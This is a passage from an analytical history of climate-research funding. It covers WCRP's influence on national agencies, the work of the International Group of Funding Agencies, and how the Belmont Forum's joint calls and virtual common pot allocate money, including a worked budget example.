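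The panel expected WCRP to attract more money if it concentrated on what the IPCC and governments needed. Baker and colleagues recommended choosing priorities from the tasks that upcoming assessments required, even if this delayed some existing projects, and argued that a tighter focus would bring better funding. This is sensible advice for a body without its own research budget. It also means that WCRP and governments would influence each other, since WCRP was to choose its priorities partly by asking what governments would pay for.

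The recommendations did not bind the sponsors. IOC (2009) reported the results to its members and proposed a joint task group with WCRP on sea-level change, which would have meant more coordination. WCRP produced an implementation plan for 2010–15, which the panel had said was missing. However, Slingo and colleagues reported that by 2017 the secretariat's finances were worse than in 2009. NSF no longer took part in WCRP's strategic discussions, and research funders in general had stopped attending, partly because they saw no strong link between the scientific committee's decisions and what the core projects did. The panel also hoped that national WCRP committees would "once again be formed" in the academies, which suggests that many had lapsed. WCRP had therefore lost two of the main ways its priorities could reach an agency.

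### Would agencies have funded the work anyway?

Agencies might support much the same climate research with or without WCRP and simply describe some of it as a contribution to the programme. Labelling research this way takes no extra work and helps satisfy politicians who want to see international cooperation. Scientists have a similar incentive. Someone who already wants to study clouds can cite a WCRP plan in the proposal without changing the study.

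Many grants match WCRP's priorities, but this does not show that WCRP influenced the grants. The scientists who write the plans often also apply for the grants, and they naturally write down the questions that they and their colleagues already want to work on. A plan drawn entirely from existing national programmes would match national grants almost perfectly without having influenced them.

Baker and colleagues saw something similar inside WCRP, whose scientific committee had published a strategy for 2005–15 and asked the core projects to identify their contributions to it. Their panel found little evidence that any project had changed or stopped an activity as a result, and warned that the strategy might deliver only what the projects were going to deliver by 2013 anyway. The warning was about WCRP's own projects, but if they could carry on as before under a new heading, a national agency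 with no obligation to the programme could surely do the same.

Model development is another case in which money and effort did not follow the stated priority. Climate models share persistent errors, for example in how they represent rain clouds, that are slow to fix. A WCRP advisory group identified 67 modelling projects under the programme and found that only a small fraction aimed to improve models rather than use them. It concluded that, despite many efforts over the years, model development still lacked leadership and the central place it deserved in WCRP. Weak leadership may partly explain why so few projects did this work. Scientists probably also find it easier to get grants and publish papers by running a model than by improving one.

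However, Slingo and colleagues heard that funding agencies used WCRP as a strategic adviser and relied heavily on its advice when they set national priorities. Some agencies knew the core projects by name, and the panel worried that abolishing those names might put research funding at risk, which suggests that agencies did pay attention to WCRP. But most of the panel's evidence came from WCRP's own groups, sponsors and partner organisations, and the panel spoke to only one representative of the research funders, a co-chair of the Belmont Forum.

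The model comparisons are the best case for WCRP's influence on national spending. Slingo and colleagues estimated that countries had invested more than US$3 billion in the sixth round, counting supercomputing and scientists' time to design the experiments and develop and run the models. They called this estimate conservative and argued that countries would not commit to the comparisons without WCRP.

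That is too strong if it covers the whole $3 billion. Countries build climate models for their own purposes, including forecasting and advice to their governments, and would have spent much of the money regardless. Baker and colleagues noted that the IPCC set the timetable for the simulations and that its needs drove the agenda of the WCRP group that organised them. Without WCRP, governments would probably still have wanted projections for the IPCC's reports, and another body might have specified the experiments.

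WCRP specified the simulations that the centres ran, so scientists could compare them. This changed how the centres used their existing computers, at very little extra cost.

Comparing an agency's calls before and after a new WCRP plan, or comparing countries that had active WCRP committees with similar countries that did not, could show whether WCRP also changed which topics agencies funded. Neither review panel made either comparison. Stammer and Cleugh intended to document which parts of national climate science rely on WCRP, but their 2021 draft left that section for later. They also did not estimate total national support, so the share of national climate research that relates to WCRP's plans is unknown, let alone the share that exists because of them.

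The evidence best fits a modest kind of steering by WCRP. It can probably do little to make an agency fund an expensive topic the agency does not already care about, but it has a better chance of changing how scientists carry out work the agency was going to fund anyway. For example, an agency that has already decided to send a research ship into the South Atlantic loses little if the ship's route fills a gap between two other countries' surveys and the ship takes its measurements in the same way as theirs.

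## The International Group of Funding Agencies, 1990 to 2014

Agencies often learned of international plans by chance. IGFA gave them a regular way to hear from the research programmes together. According to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 17*, its main aim when it began in 1990 was to improve international coordination of funding for WCRP and the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP), which studied the chemistry and biology of the Earth. Two younger programmes also sought IGFA's help. The Human Dimensions Programme studied how people cause and respond to environmental change, and DIVERSITAS studied biodiversity.

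By October 1997, when it met in Tucson, Arizona, IGFA was an informal group of agencies and ministries from 21 countries and the European Union, according to its *Meeting Report No. 9*. Members included NSF, the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and Japan's Environment Agency. Most came from rich countries, although India and Russia sent people in 1995 and South Africa did in 2001. Between 14 and 18 countries were represented at each of the meetings of 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2005. IGFA had no permanent staff. One member at a time ran its secretariat, which moved with the chair from NSF to the Dutch research council in 1995, then to Norway and to Germany.

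In the late 1990s IGFA's stated goals were for members to tell each other about funding, talk to the international research organisations, and deal with particular issues as they arose. None of these required anyone to spend money. The wording became more ambitious after the 2001 meeting in Stockholm. IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 13* (2002) gave the goal as "to foster Global Change Research", and members were to act on shared issues at home and "when appropriate through coordinated international actions". Each agency could still decide that international action was not appropriate. The new list of topics included the best use of the money available for research and its coordination.

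### National reports and working groups

Before each annual meeting, members wrote reports on their country's budgets, new programmes and links with international research, which they summarised at the meeting in five or ten minutes. The reports gave a rough picture of the funding trend. At the 1995 meeting in Kyoto, most agencies expected stable budgets and some expected large cuts, according to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 7*. Two years later funding looked more stable than members had feared, and by 2000 most countries reported increases. But the reports were hard to combine into a total. When members described how they paid for coordination in 2000, IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 12* (2001) gave no overall figure because countries disagreed about what counted as coordination money.

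Working groups were supposed to continue IGFA's work between meetings. In 1997 there were five, on the human dimensions of environmental change, observations and data, relations with aid agencies, links between science and policy, and a survey of resources. They depended on how much time the chair and a few volunteers could spare. By 1999 the group on observations and data apparently had no fixed membership and had not met for several years. The group on aid agencies was more active but achieved little. Between 1994 and 1999 it visited aid agencies in a number of countries and found real collaboration with research funders in very few. IGFA attributed this to aid agencies and research funders having different reasons for training scientists in poor countries.

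At the meetings, the heads of the research programmes also described their recent results and money problems and took questions from members. Chris Rapley, who directed IGBP, said in 1995 that IGFA provided a reality check on the programmes' plans. At Tucson, members described IGFA as the only place where science programmes and funding agencies met, and called its influence "socializing decision making". They seem to have meant that an official who knew a programme's director and had heard the case for a project would be more receptive to a proposal, which is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

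### The survey of needs and spending

IGFA's most ambitious effort was a survey comparing what the programmes needed with what agencies were spending. After the first round, in 1992, it was unclear whether some members' figures were complete. For the second, experts from 15 countries met in 1995 and agreed on a standard form for listing individual projects. National committees of the programmes were asked to help sort the projects into three categories: core research, which the international programmes coordinated; contributing research, which was national or regional work that also served their aims; and other relevant research. Meanwhile, the programmes estimated how much money each of their own projects required.

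The total for 1995 was US$2,114 million. Preliminary results, which IGFA discussed in Tucson, suggested that this was enough for most parts of the programmes. Core research alone did not meet some projects' needs, but core and contributing research together did. Much of the money was therefore going to suitable research that had no link to the international networks. Members concluded that they could close the gap by favouring proposals with such a link and by adding small amounts of money for coordination.

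This finding was useful because it shifted attention from the size of research budgets to the cost of connecting the projects. It was also convenient for agencies, since moving a project from the contributing category to the core one costs very little. IGFA insisted that such a move was more than reclassification. That is true if scientists change how they take their measurements so that others can use them. If they only add the programme's name to their project, the reported figures improve but the science does not change. It was impossible to tell the two cases apart from the figures, and the programmes had estimated their own needs.

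IGFA dropped its plan for a third survey because some members said in Beijing in 1999 that they could not supply details of individual projects, especially those that other sources paid for. Without these details, nobody could sort the research into categories or compare it with the programmes' needs. Several members had already complained about the work involved in the second survey, and the programmes didn't want another one because research projects were getting money but coordination was not. IGFA asked for national totals instead, from which it could conclude only that funding in 1999 was probably at least as high as in 1995.

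### Ten years of requests from the Human Dimensions Programme

The Human Dimensions Programme asked for money in Kyoto in 1995. IGFA's working group on the subject had already assessed the programme and had doubts. The programme had become more open and better organised, but only one of its six proposed themes, land use, had a well-developed plan. A few members were ready to support the programme, and a few questioned whether it was needed yet. Most preferred to wait and see, and would not increase their contributions in the meantime.

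IGFA's chair, Robert Corell of NSF, wrote to ICSU, which was about to become a sponsor of the programme. He explained that IGFA "is not a funding agency itself" and could not make commitments for its members, and warned that the programme's two-year plan looked too ambitious for the money it was likely to get. He suggested splitting the budget in two. A modest core budget, mostly Swiss government money, would pay for the secretariat. For specific activities, the programme would submit proposals to one or more agencies, which would judge them case by case. IGFA also offered to consult interested members about coordinated voluntary commitments.

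This was good advice, and probably more useful to ICSU than a polite expression of interest. The commitments were harder to get. By the Tucson meeting, the programme had an office in Bonn, a new director and a shorter list of priorities, but some members had still not said what they could pay. IGFA gave them until 31 January 1998 and began its own assessment of the programme, which was favourable. During 1999 the chairs of IGFA and its working group wrote to members twice. Some replied with firm support, some replied with reluctance, and several did not reply. Uno Svedin, the Swedish official who chaired the working group, called the response meagre.

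Germany and the United States provided more than 80% of the secretariat's funding in 1999, and both had just renewed their support for three years. Svedin asked the other members not to take Germany's willingness to pay as a reason to hold back.

More letters in 2000 brought few replies. Svedin was puzzled that support for the programme had stopped growing while research on its subject was expanding in many countries. He wondered whether agencies found it easier to pay for a project office at home, which made their country the leader in something, than to contribute to a secretariat elsewhere. In 2001 IGFA tried a firmer approach and asked the programme for a target budget, with a suggested contribution for each agency and a list of what would have to stop if the money did not come.

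When members met in Alexandria, Virginia, in October 2005, the programme expected to spend $1.9 million that year. Nine countries contributed, compared with 39 for IGBP, and Germany and the United States still provided over 80% of the money, according to IGFA. Letters, deadlines, a good review and a proposed scale of contributions had not noticeably broadened the programme's support. However, the working group thought wider backing would make it easier for Germany to go on paying, and even the attention of other agencies may have had some effect on officials in Bonn. The programme had also narrowed its plans, much as IGFA had urged, so IGFA appears to have influenced the programme's design more than its income.

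### Who would pay for offices and secretariats

DIVERSITAS did better, at least at first. When the Beijing meeting opened in October 1999, the programme had no executive director because it could not afford one, and its chair said that it would have to close without more money. IGFA invited a two-year proposal by 17 December. DIVERSITAS asked for $346,000 for 2000 and $395,000 for 2001. Several agencies promised a total of $215,000 a year, or 58% of the request. This was enough to start recruiting a director and keep the programme alive, but too little to guarantee its committee meetings or start new work. A year later the programme was close to a full relaunch, and IGFA was again urging members that had given nothing to contribute.

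The sums were small next to the survey's $2,114 million. A paper on "glue money" that IGFA published with its Tucson report used IGBP's experience to estimate the cost of coordination at 1–2% of the cost of the research, which would be $21–42 million a year for the survey total. In 2005 Thomas Rosswall, ICSU's executive director, gave a lower range of 0.5–1%. Even at the lowest of these rates, the shortfall at DIVERSITAS was a tiny part of the estimated total cost of coordination.

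Most of the argument was about project offices. In 1995 Rapley estimated that a typical IGBP project office needed $550,000–750,000 and said that many had too little money, so people spent valuable time raising small amounts. One of his suggestions was "top slicing", which meant setting aside part of the money for IGBP-related research to pay for the offices. IGFA asked its steering committee to draft a plan. The Tucson paper then argued that a few scientific officers in each project did the preparatory work that allowed busy senior scientists to win grants for workshops and joint analyses. It reported that IGBP projects with well-staffed offices achieved most of their objectives and that those without did much worse. Offices probably do help, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a project that is already doing well will find it easier to attract a host for its office.

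Agencies preferred to pay for coordination in the ways they paid for research. They encouraged scientists to include small amounts for it in their grant applications, and in 1999 they asked the programmes to write proposals that reviewers could judge by their expected outputs. This kind of review works well for a workshop with a date and a planned publication, but badly for a secretariat, which spends much of its time answering letters, organising committees and keeping track of who is doing what. Reviewers can easily rank that work below a promising experiment.

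WCRP had less trouble with funding than the newer programmes. It reported a deficit in project office funding in 1999, but a year later its director, David Carson, told IGFA that the secretariat's main problem was two vacant senior posts rather than money. Most of the secretariat's money came through WMO, an intergovernmental sponsor, so WCRP avoided the yearly search for contributors that wore down the Human Dimensions Programme. NASA, NERC, Norway and three French agencies were the main funders of its project offices. Across all the programmes, however, seven project offices were nearing the end of their normal funding periods, and any extension depended on decisions by individual countries.

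IGFA could not pay for such things itself, even on a very small scale. It was a partner in the Integrated Global Observing Strategy, which linked space agencies and other organisations that observe the Earth. When the partners were asked in 2001 to share the cost of one staff post, IGFA's members decided that this was not appropriate at the time.

### Why IGFA could inform but not commit

Some members wanted IGFA to remain informal. In Kyoto the British delegate, Steve Morgan, said this was of paramount importance to the UK, and that IGFA should become neither a "super-funding agency" nor a lobbying group. The European Union's delegate also wanted it to facilitate rather than coordinate. Informality let agencies join without changing their rules or asking their governments for money, and let their staff speak fairly freely about their budgets. A group that required payments would probably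 have had fewer members.

The drawback was that the people who attended could rarely speak for their agencies on funding. In Beijing they tried to solve this by drafting a document for their councils and governing bodies to endorse. It would contain no direct financial commitment, but they recognised that each agency would still have to approve it. The first draft was a memorandum of understanding. In Zürich in 2000, members questioned its status and whether it was needed, changed the title to "Statement on the Mode of Operation" and cut much of the legal language. The final text said that the parties "shall work together and make their best efforts" to secure adequate and stable funding for coordination.

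IGFA asked for signatures by 1 January 2001. By October of that year, 11 agencies had signed, along with ICSU and three of the four programmes. Since the group covered 21 countries and the EU, that was at most half the membership. Some agencies may have thought a promise of best efforts was not worth the paperwork, and others may have feared that a programme would later hold them to it. Either way, delegates who could not get a signature on a document that specified no sum were unlikely to secure a yearly payment.

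In 1999 members had also discussed a "two-track" model to improve the planning of new projects. A programme would tell IGFA early that it was considering a project. While scientists wrote the science plan, interested agencies would work out who could pay for the research and the office, and the two plans would then be combined. This would have dealt with a basic weakness of the system, in which scientists finished a plan before anyone asked whether there was money for it. The Zürich statement endorsed the idea, but five years later Rosswall still listed the early involvement of funding agencies in planning as something ICSU hoped to achieve.

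At the Stockholm meeting in 2001, IGFA's German chair, Hansvolker Ziegler, proposed five steps towards steadier funding. Members considered that they were already doing the first three, which involved lead agencies in each country, a broader research community and informal talks between funders. The fourth was a list of expected contributions based on each country's wealth or research activity, and the fifth was to negotiate jointly and pass the money through one institution. IGFA asked its staff group to prepare options, so the steps that would have tied agencies to specific sums remained under study.

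John Lawton of NERC raised the other question, whether IGFA should set research priorities. He proposed choosing no more than ten questions, such as what will happen to the carbon that plants and soils absorb as the world warms. He argued that physicists and astronomers had agreed on their priorities and then won large sums for them, and that agencies might be more willing to pay for things they had chosen together. The comparison is not quite fair, since astronomers can unite behind a telescope, while a question about carbon in soils leads to hundreds of small projects in different countries. Some people also thought IGFA should not set priorities at all. Roland Fuchs, who ran a network that trained scientists in developing countries, had said in 1995 that this was a job for the scientific community. Members agreed with Lawton that priorities mattered and decided to describe their national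 methods for setting them in the next year's reports.

The Alexandria meeting ended in much the same way. Margaret Leinen of NSF, then IGFA's chair, had written beforehand to the programme directors, in light of the state of agencies' budgets, about their project offices, large conferences and regular reviews of their work. The directors discussed the letter with IGFA's steering committee, and the full meeting then took up the subject. IGFA recorded a commitment "to communicate and work together".

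### The Belmont Forum and the merger

The Belmont Forum began after a conference that NSF and NERC hosted in June 2009. IGFA's delegates were mostly programme managers and advisers, who had to persuade their superiors at home. The Forum brought together heads of agencies, who could commit their organisations within the limits of their budgets, and it took its name from the place in Maryland where they met. It acted as IGFA's council of principals, a senior group above the annual meeting, while the programme managers went on meeting. Eight years after Lawton's paper, his old agency, NERC, was helping to create a body that could act on a shared list of priorities.

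The Forum's first product was the Belmont Challenge, a statement of what its members wanted from research. They asked for the knowledge people need to avoid or adapt to harmful environmental change, including extreme events such as floods and droughts. This would require regional predictions for the coming decades, better observing systems, and services to deliver the results to users. Natural and social scientists would have to work together, and funders would have to coordinate better across borders. Some of these needs had already appeared on the list of gaps that scientists drew up in Sydney in 2007.

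The procedure had changed more than the subject matter. At IGFA's meetings, the programmes presented their plans and asked for money, and the agencies responded one at a time, if at all. With the Belmont Challenge, the agencies described the research they wanted, and scientists would then have to submit proposals for it. Agency heads could more easily defend spending on goals their agencies had helped to write. The new procedure gave the programmes less control over the agenda, although their scientists could still apply for the grants and advise the agencies.

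The Challenge was still only a statement, and agencies with different rules needed an agreed way to act on it. In 2012 they adopted a memorandum of understanding for joint calls. Each agency would normally fund its own country's researchers, so little grant money would have to cross borders.

After that, keeping two groups made little sense. Agencies such as NSF and NERC belonged to both, and only the Forum had a way to turn an agreed priority into grants. The groups merged in 2014, most likely because they duplicated each other, though some members valued the broader exchange of information that IGFA had provided.

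## How a Belmont Forum joint call works

The Belmont Forum's members run joint calls under a memorandum of understanding that 12 agencies from ten countries signed in London on 28 March 2012. They opened the first call on 15 April, according to Alisson, a reporter at the news service of FAPESP, the research foundation of the state of São Paulo. The Forum uses the term Collaborative Research Action for a joint call and its resulting projects. There have been 23 calls so far, each with its own theme and group of funders, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2024*.

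### Joint decisions, national money

The agencies signed FAPESP's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Belmont Forum Collaborative Research Actions*. Its central rule is that the funders issue the call and evaluate the proposals together, and then each pays with national money under national rules. An agency may fund researchers in another country if its own rules allow it, but it doesn't have to. This arrangement let the agencies cooperate without solving the cross-border funding problem that IGFA had discussed in Beijing.

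The memorandum has no legal force. The signatories agreed to make every reasonable effort to carry it out within their budgets, and to settle disputes through talks between senior executives. Any signatory can withdraw by writing to the others, and each decides call by call whether to take part. As written, these terms are hardly firmer than IGFA's "best efforts" statement, but each Belmont Forum call has its own implementation plan, which lists the agencies taking part and the amount each expects to provide. An agency can therefore agree to a specific sum for a specific purpose, which is easier to approve than an open-ended promise to support coordination.

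Agencies can contribute without providing new money, or any money at all. SSHRC, Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities, signed the memorandum without offering additional or dedicated research funds, and invited Canadian researchers to develop proposals on the Forum's themes. Agencies can also contribute staff time or help scientists to take part. But under the terms of reference in Belmont Forum (2015), a member must have taken part in at least one joint call and must contribute to the secretariat in cash or in kind, conditions that IGFA had not set for its members.

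### From a theme to a call

According to *Evaluation of the Belmont Forum* (Vermeer, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues, 2020), a review the Forum commissioned, members normally propose topics for calls to the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members. The plenary discusses each topic and votes on whether to take it into scoping, the stage at which funders settle what the call will cover. A call goes ahead only if at least three members support it.

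Future Earth, an international research programme, may also propose one theme a year. It grew out of IGBP, the Human Dimensions Programme and DIVERSITAS, so the programmes that had spent years asking IGFA for money gained a regular way to propose themes to the funders. WCRP stayed outside Future Earth, so its scientists probably have to persuade a member to propose any theme they want a call on.

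Funders do most of the scoping in workshops with a few invited experts and other interested people. A member proposing a theme has to explain how it connects with existing programmes, though Vermeer and colleagues did not establish how closely anyone checks this explanation. Scoping is also the best time for outside organisations to join. In its description on openresearch.amsterdam, the Forum welcomes any organisation that can provide money or in-kind support, including non-members, and encourages early contact so that the organisation can help design the call.

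The process can take a year or more because the plenary decides on themes and usually meets once a year. In June 2024, for example, the Forum held scoping activities in Helsinki for a second call on oceans and a call on the resilience of vulnerable areas. It approved both for launch in 2025. In December 2024 an online plenary approved a second call on pathways to sustainability, which was to open in 2025 or 2026.

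### Pledges and coordinators

Once enough members are interested, each participating agency names one representative to a group of programme coordinators that takes charge of the call. One agency also sets up a programme office, at its own expense, to publish the call, receive the proposals and organise the review. Applicants can ask a contact person at their national agency about eligibility and which costs the agency will cover.

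The Belmont Forum ran its first call jointly with the research councils of the G8 countries, which had already held two joint calls of their own. The call had two themes, freshwater security and coastal vulnerability, each with its own coordinators, reviewers and programme office. NSF hosted the freshwater office and NERC the coastal one. The table gives the agencies' pledges in millions of euros, taken from the plan for the call (Belmont Forum, 2012).

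| Country | Freshwater security | Coastal vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil (São Paulo) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Canada | 1.5 | – |
| France | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| India | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| South Africa | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| United States | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Australia | in kind | in kind |
| **Total in cash** | **9.55** | **7.75** |

Russia's agency also appears in the plan, but without a figure.

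The call invited projects costing €1 million to €2 million, with researchers from at least three participating countries. If three countries split a €1 million project equally, each would pay about €333,000, more than South Africa had pledged for either theme. India could have paid for one such share per theme. Team members do not have to request equal amounts, so South African researchers could still take smaller roles, but their agency's money would run out after one or two projects.

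Funders usually pledge very different amounts to a call. Vermeer and colleagues found that a funder's contribution to a call averaged about €1.2 million and ranged from €60,000 to €4 million. That range excludes the European Commission's contribution to a call on biodiversity.

The 2012 pledges were also provisional. An agency could change its pledge once it knew its budget, and it did not have to fund any particular project even if it had the money. Coastal projects ultimately received €10.8 million, about €3 million more than agencies had pledged in cash, while freshwater projects received €7.8 million, almost €2 million less. These differences may partly reflect how the evaluators counted contributions, but they suggest that agencies adjusted their spending after seeing the proposals.

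### Joint review

Researchers must first find partners abroad. In March 2012, shortly before the first call opened, the funders launched an online system to match researchers with potential collaborators. Under the memorandum, a project must include natural scientists, social scientists and people who will use the results, such as officials, regulators, companies or communities.

The first call had two stages. Teams submitted short pre-proposals by 20 July 2012, and a panel of experts chose which teams to invite to write full proposals. The invited teams had from 20 September to 20 December to write them. Outside reviewers assessed the full proposals by February 2013, and the panel met again in March to recommend the best. Agencies were to make their formal decisions in April and May, and projects were to start from June, about 14 months after the call opened.

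Each agency nominates two panel members and pays their travel costs. The chair and vice-chair should ideally come from a country with no agency in the call, so that neither has a national budget at stake. In 2012 the panel judged each project's scientific quality, user involvement, mix of disciplines and management. It also had to consider whether the contributions requested from each country were well balanced, so a team that requested nearly all its money from one agency could lose marks even if that agency was willing to pay.

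After the panel has ranked the proposals, the programme coordinators meet its chair and agree on a common list of projects to recommend, taking account of how much money each agency has. Each agency then makes its own formal decision under its own procedures. An agency could in principle still reject a project that everyone else wanted, but the coordinators would normally know of any difficulty by then, since each represents a funding agency.

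The Forum has since changed some of these procedures. The memorandum required applications in English, but in 2024 the Forum tried also accepting them in French, Portuguese and Spanish for calls on Africa and on tropical forests. That year it also banned reviewers from using AI tools, to keep proposals confidential.

### One project, several grants

The programme office tells applicants the results, and the agencies agree to say nothing until it has. Each team in a successful project then hears from its own country's agency, which sets up the grant, pays it and checks how the team spends it. A project with teams in five countries therefore has five grants, usually with five sets of rules on eligible costs and research ethics. Each team must also meet its own agency's intellectual property requirements, and the teams must settle any conflicts between them among themselves before the work starts.

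Vermeer and colleagues had difficulty reaching researchers for their survey and interviews, and concluded that quite a few did not know they had received money through the Belmont Forum. These researchers had dealt mainly with a programme office or a European coordinator.

Separate grants also mean that one agency can hold up a project after everyone has agreed to it. Under the memorandum, if an agency cannot confirm its money within two months of the coordinators' recommendation, the others may re-evaluate the project and try to find a solution. If two or more agencies cannot confirm, the project gets no funding. This protects the remaining agencies from paying for part of a project that cannot work without the rest, but it also means that a proposal can pass every stage of scientific review and still fail because of a budget decision in one or two countries.

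### The virtual common pot

Funders call this arrangement a virtual common pot. They choose projects from one list as though they shared a budget, but each pays only its own country's researchers. The alternative is a real common pot, in which funders pay into a single fund that can support any winning team. The Global Research Alliance's *Joint Programming* (2017), a presentation to a group of countries that cooperate on research into greenhouse gases from farming, offers both options. In its "virtual fund", each funder sets a maximum budget in advance. Its "central fund" has little or no restriction on paying researchers in other countries.

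The difference matters when one funder runs out of money before the others. Let B_i be the budget of funder i, and let c_ij be the amount that project j needs from funder i. The funders go down the ranking and can pay for project j only if, for every funder i that the project needs,

c_ij ≤ B_i − (what funder i has already promised to projects chosen before j).

If one of a project's funders has run out of money, the project can't go ahead, however much the others have left. With a real common pot, the project's total cost only has to fit within what remains in the fund. A real common pot can pay for every set of projects that separate budgets of the same total size can, and for some sets that they can't.

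An invented example shows how much this can change the outcome. Funders A, B and C have budgets of €4 million, €2 million and €1 million. The three top-ranked projects each need €1 million from A and €0.5 million each from B and C. The fourth and fifth each need €1 million from A, €0.5 million from B and nothing from C.

The first two projects cost €2 million each and use up all of C's money. A still has €2 million and B has €1 million, but the third project needs money from C as well. If the funders stop there, they support two projects and spend €4 million of their €7 million. If they skip the third project, A and B can pay for the fourth and fifth. The funders then support four projects and spend the full €7 million, but they reject the third project in favour of two that the panel considered weaker.

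With a real common pot of €7 million, the funders can follow the panel's ranking exactly and pay for the top three projects, which cost €6 million in total. The remaining €1 million is not enough for the fourth, which costs €1.5 million. However, C's researchers receive €1.5 million although C paid in only €1 million, while A's researchers receive €3 million although A paid in €4 million. If the funders returned the unspent €1 million in proportion to what each paid in, C's net contribution would fall to about €0.86 million, widening the gap between what C paid and what its researchers received.

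This example leaves out the Belmont Forum's rule that each project needs research groups from at least three countries taking part in the call. If A, B and C were the only funders, the fourth and fifth projects would be ineligible unless researchers from C's country joined without funding from C. Skipping the third project would then achieve nothing, and €3 million would stay unspent. In a call with only three countries, every project needs all of them, so the smallest budget can limit the whole call. With more countries, teams can form other combinations when one agency's money runs out.

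Applicants can also see which agencies have little to spend. To improve its chances, a team has a reason to leave out a partner from C's country, even if that partner is the best person for the work. The panel ranks only the projects that teams submit, so it may not see some of the effect of a small budget.

### Remedies for an empty budget

The Belmont Forum aims to fund as many of the highest-ranked proposals as possible, and the memorandum lists four kinds of flexibility that can help. An agency may leave some of its money unspent if there are too few good proposals, rather than fund weak projects to use up its budget. Some agencies may be able to find extra money, pay foreign teams directly, or pay them through a subcontract, in which a team at home receives the grant and pays a team abroad for part of the work. Subcontracting probably suits agencies that worry about auditing, because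 the grant holder is in the agency's own country and follows rules the agency knows.

European joint programmes face the same problem. In the Joint Programming Initiatives, European countries coordinate their national research on a shared topic, such as the oceans or food supply, and each country usually pays for its own researchers. The ERA-NETs, which began as EU-funded networks of national agencies, use another remedy. According to Vermeer and colleagues, they moved towards "topping-up" individual joint calls, adding EU money to what the countries provide. The Belmont Forum has run several calls with BiodivERsA, an ERA-NET on biodiversity.

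A small top-up can make a difference, but only if the funders use it to fill the gap. Suppose an outside body adds €0.5 million to the invented call. If the funders divide it in proportion to their own budgets, C receives only about €70,000, and the third project still cannot go ahead. If they use all of it to pay C's team in the third project, they can fund the top four projects. European funders call this a mixed mode, because it combines separate national budgets with a small real common pot.

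The table compares the options for the invented call. It leaves out the three-country rule and assumes that the funders always follow the ranking.

| What the funders do | Projects they pay for | Total spent (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first project that they cannot pay for | 1, 2 | 4.0 |
| Skip it and continue | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 7.0 |
| Have A pay C's team in the third project | 1, 2, 3 | 6.0 |
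| Cut the grants of C's teams by a third | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7.0 |
| Use a €0.5 million top-up to fill C's gap | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7.5 |
| Create a real common pot | 1, 2, 3 | 6.0 |

Cutting grants seems to be the cheapest answer, since it funds the top four projects without new money. But C's researchers then have to do the same work for two thirds of what they asked for, or do less of it. If applicants come to expect such cuts, they may ask for more than they need.

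When A pays C's team, the outcome is the same as with a real common pot, and A's researchers get less than A had set aside for them. An agency may accept this once for an excellent project. If it happens in every call, C has little reason to raise its budget, because a richer agency will cover the difference. An outside top-up avoids a direct transfer between the two countries, which is probably why it is easier to defend at home, although European taxpayers still supply the money. Outside Europe, the Forum has no comparable central budget, so it depends on whichever agencies have extra money or permission to spend it abroad.

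### Strains in the procedure

Vermeer and colleagues found that most of the grant holders they surveyed were satisfied with how the calls worked. They surveyed 138, out of some 1,600 people the Forum had invited. The Forum did not give them access to unsuccessful applicants, so the results come only from people with good reason to be pleased. More problems emerged in the evaluators' interviews and in a separate survey of members.

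One problem was that too few people took part in scoping. Funders did most of the work themselves, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, since a scientist who helps to write a call could have an unfair advantage when applying to it. Few outsiders attended the workshops, and it was often unclear why the funders had chosen them. Interviewees said that participants from poorer countries could find it hard to keep up with the pace set by northern members. Four of the 18 members and partners who answered the survey thought that the calls overlapped to a large extent with other programmes. A wider group of experts might have pointed out any such overlap earlier. Scoping moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, which let more people join, but the evaluators finished too soon to judge the results.

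Timetables were another difficulty, because a joint call has to fit every agency's dates for setting budgets, opening competitions and making awards. For the first call, agencies had to say in early 2012 how much they would contribute to grants to be awarded in spring 2013. Vermeer and colleagues found that some members, especially in Europe, were having increasing trouble matching their procedures to the Forum's. Governments in several countries were putting more of their research councils' money into focused programmes, which left the councils less freedom over how to use it. An official who could once have set aside part of a general budget for a joint call may now have to find a national programme with a suitable theme and closing date.

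Grant holders also have to report twice. In the first call, every team reported to its national agency, and the leader of each project sent another report to the programme office. Vermeer and colleagues thought that aligning these requirements was the main remaining way to make the calls more efficient for researchers. The Forum could collect more of the reports centrally, but members would lose some independence and the secretariat would have more work. Alternatively, it could ask for less information, but it would then know less about its projects.

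It is hard to tell how heavy this burden is. In the survey, 57% of grant holders were satisfied or very satisfied with the Forum's paperwork, and only 5% were dissatisfied. But the question did not cover paperwork for national agencies, and the evaluators had to assume that respondents could separate the two. Project leaders also usually do most of the reporting, and about half of the respondents were not leaders.

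The virtual common pot most disadvantages researchers whose country has no agency in the call. They may join a project under the memorandum, but the participating agencies have no duty to pay them. A scientist in a low-income country can therefore help design a study and be named on the proposal, but must find money for staff and fieldwork elsewhere. Vermeer and colleagues attributed the low participation of poorer countries largely to a lack of research funding there. According to the Forum, only about 7.4% of the people in its projects up to 2024 came from low- and middle-income countries. That looks low for a group whose paying members include agencies in Brazil, India and South Africa, so the Forum may be using a narrow definition.

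Sweden's aid agency, SIDA, paid for participants from low- and middle-income countries in the 2018 call on oceans, and the UK's research funding body did the same in a call on climate and health. In the oceans call, SIDA, the Swedish research council Formas and NSF together funded a project to rebuild coral reefs in Madagascar. The University of Toliara in Madagascar led it with Harvard and Stockholm universities, and between 2021 and 2024 the team employed hundreds of local people to build limestone structures and stock them with marine life. Aid agencies can pay for this work because their purpose is to spend money in poorer countries, whereas research councils usually do so only as an exception. But each donor chooses which calls to support, so a scientist in Madagascar can receive money from the next one only if a donor joins it.

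## What the Belmont Forum's calls achieved

IGFA spent more than 20 years asking agencies to act on shared priorities. The Belmont Forum's first projects were due to start within about four years of its founding conference, so the joint calls clearly got money to scientists. It is much less clear whether they changed how agencies spent the rest of their budgets, which hold nearly all research money. Most of the evidence comes from the evaluation by Vermeer and colleagues, which the Forum commissioned for its tenth anniversary.

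### The evaluation

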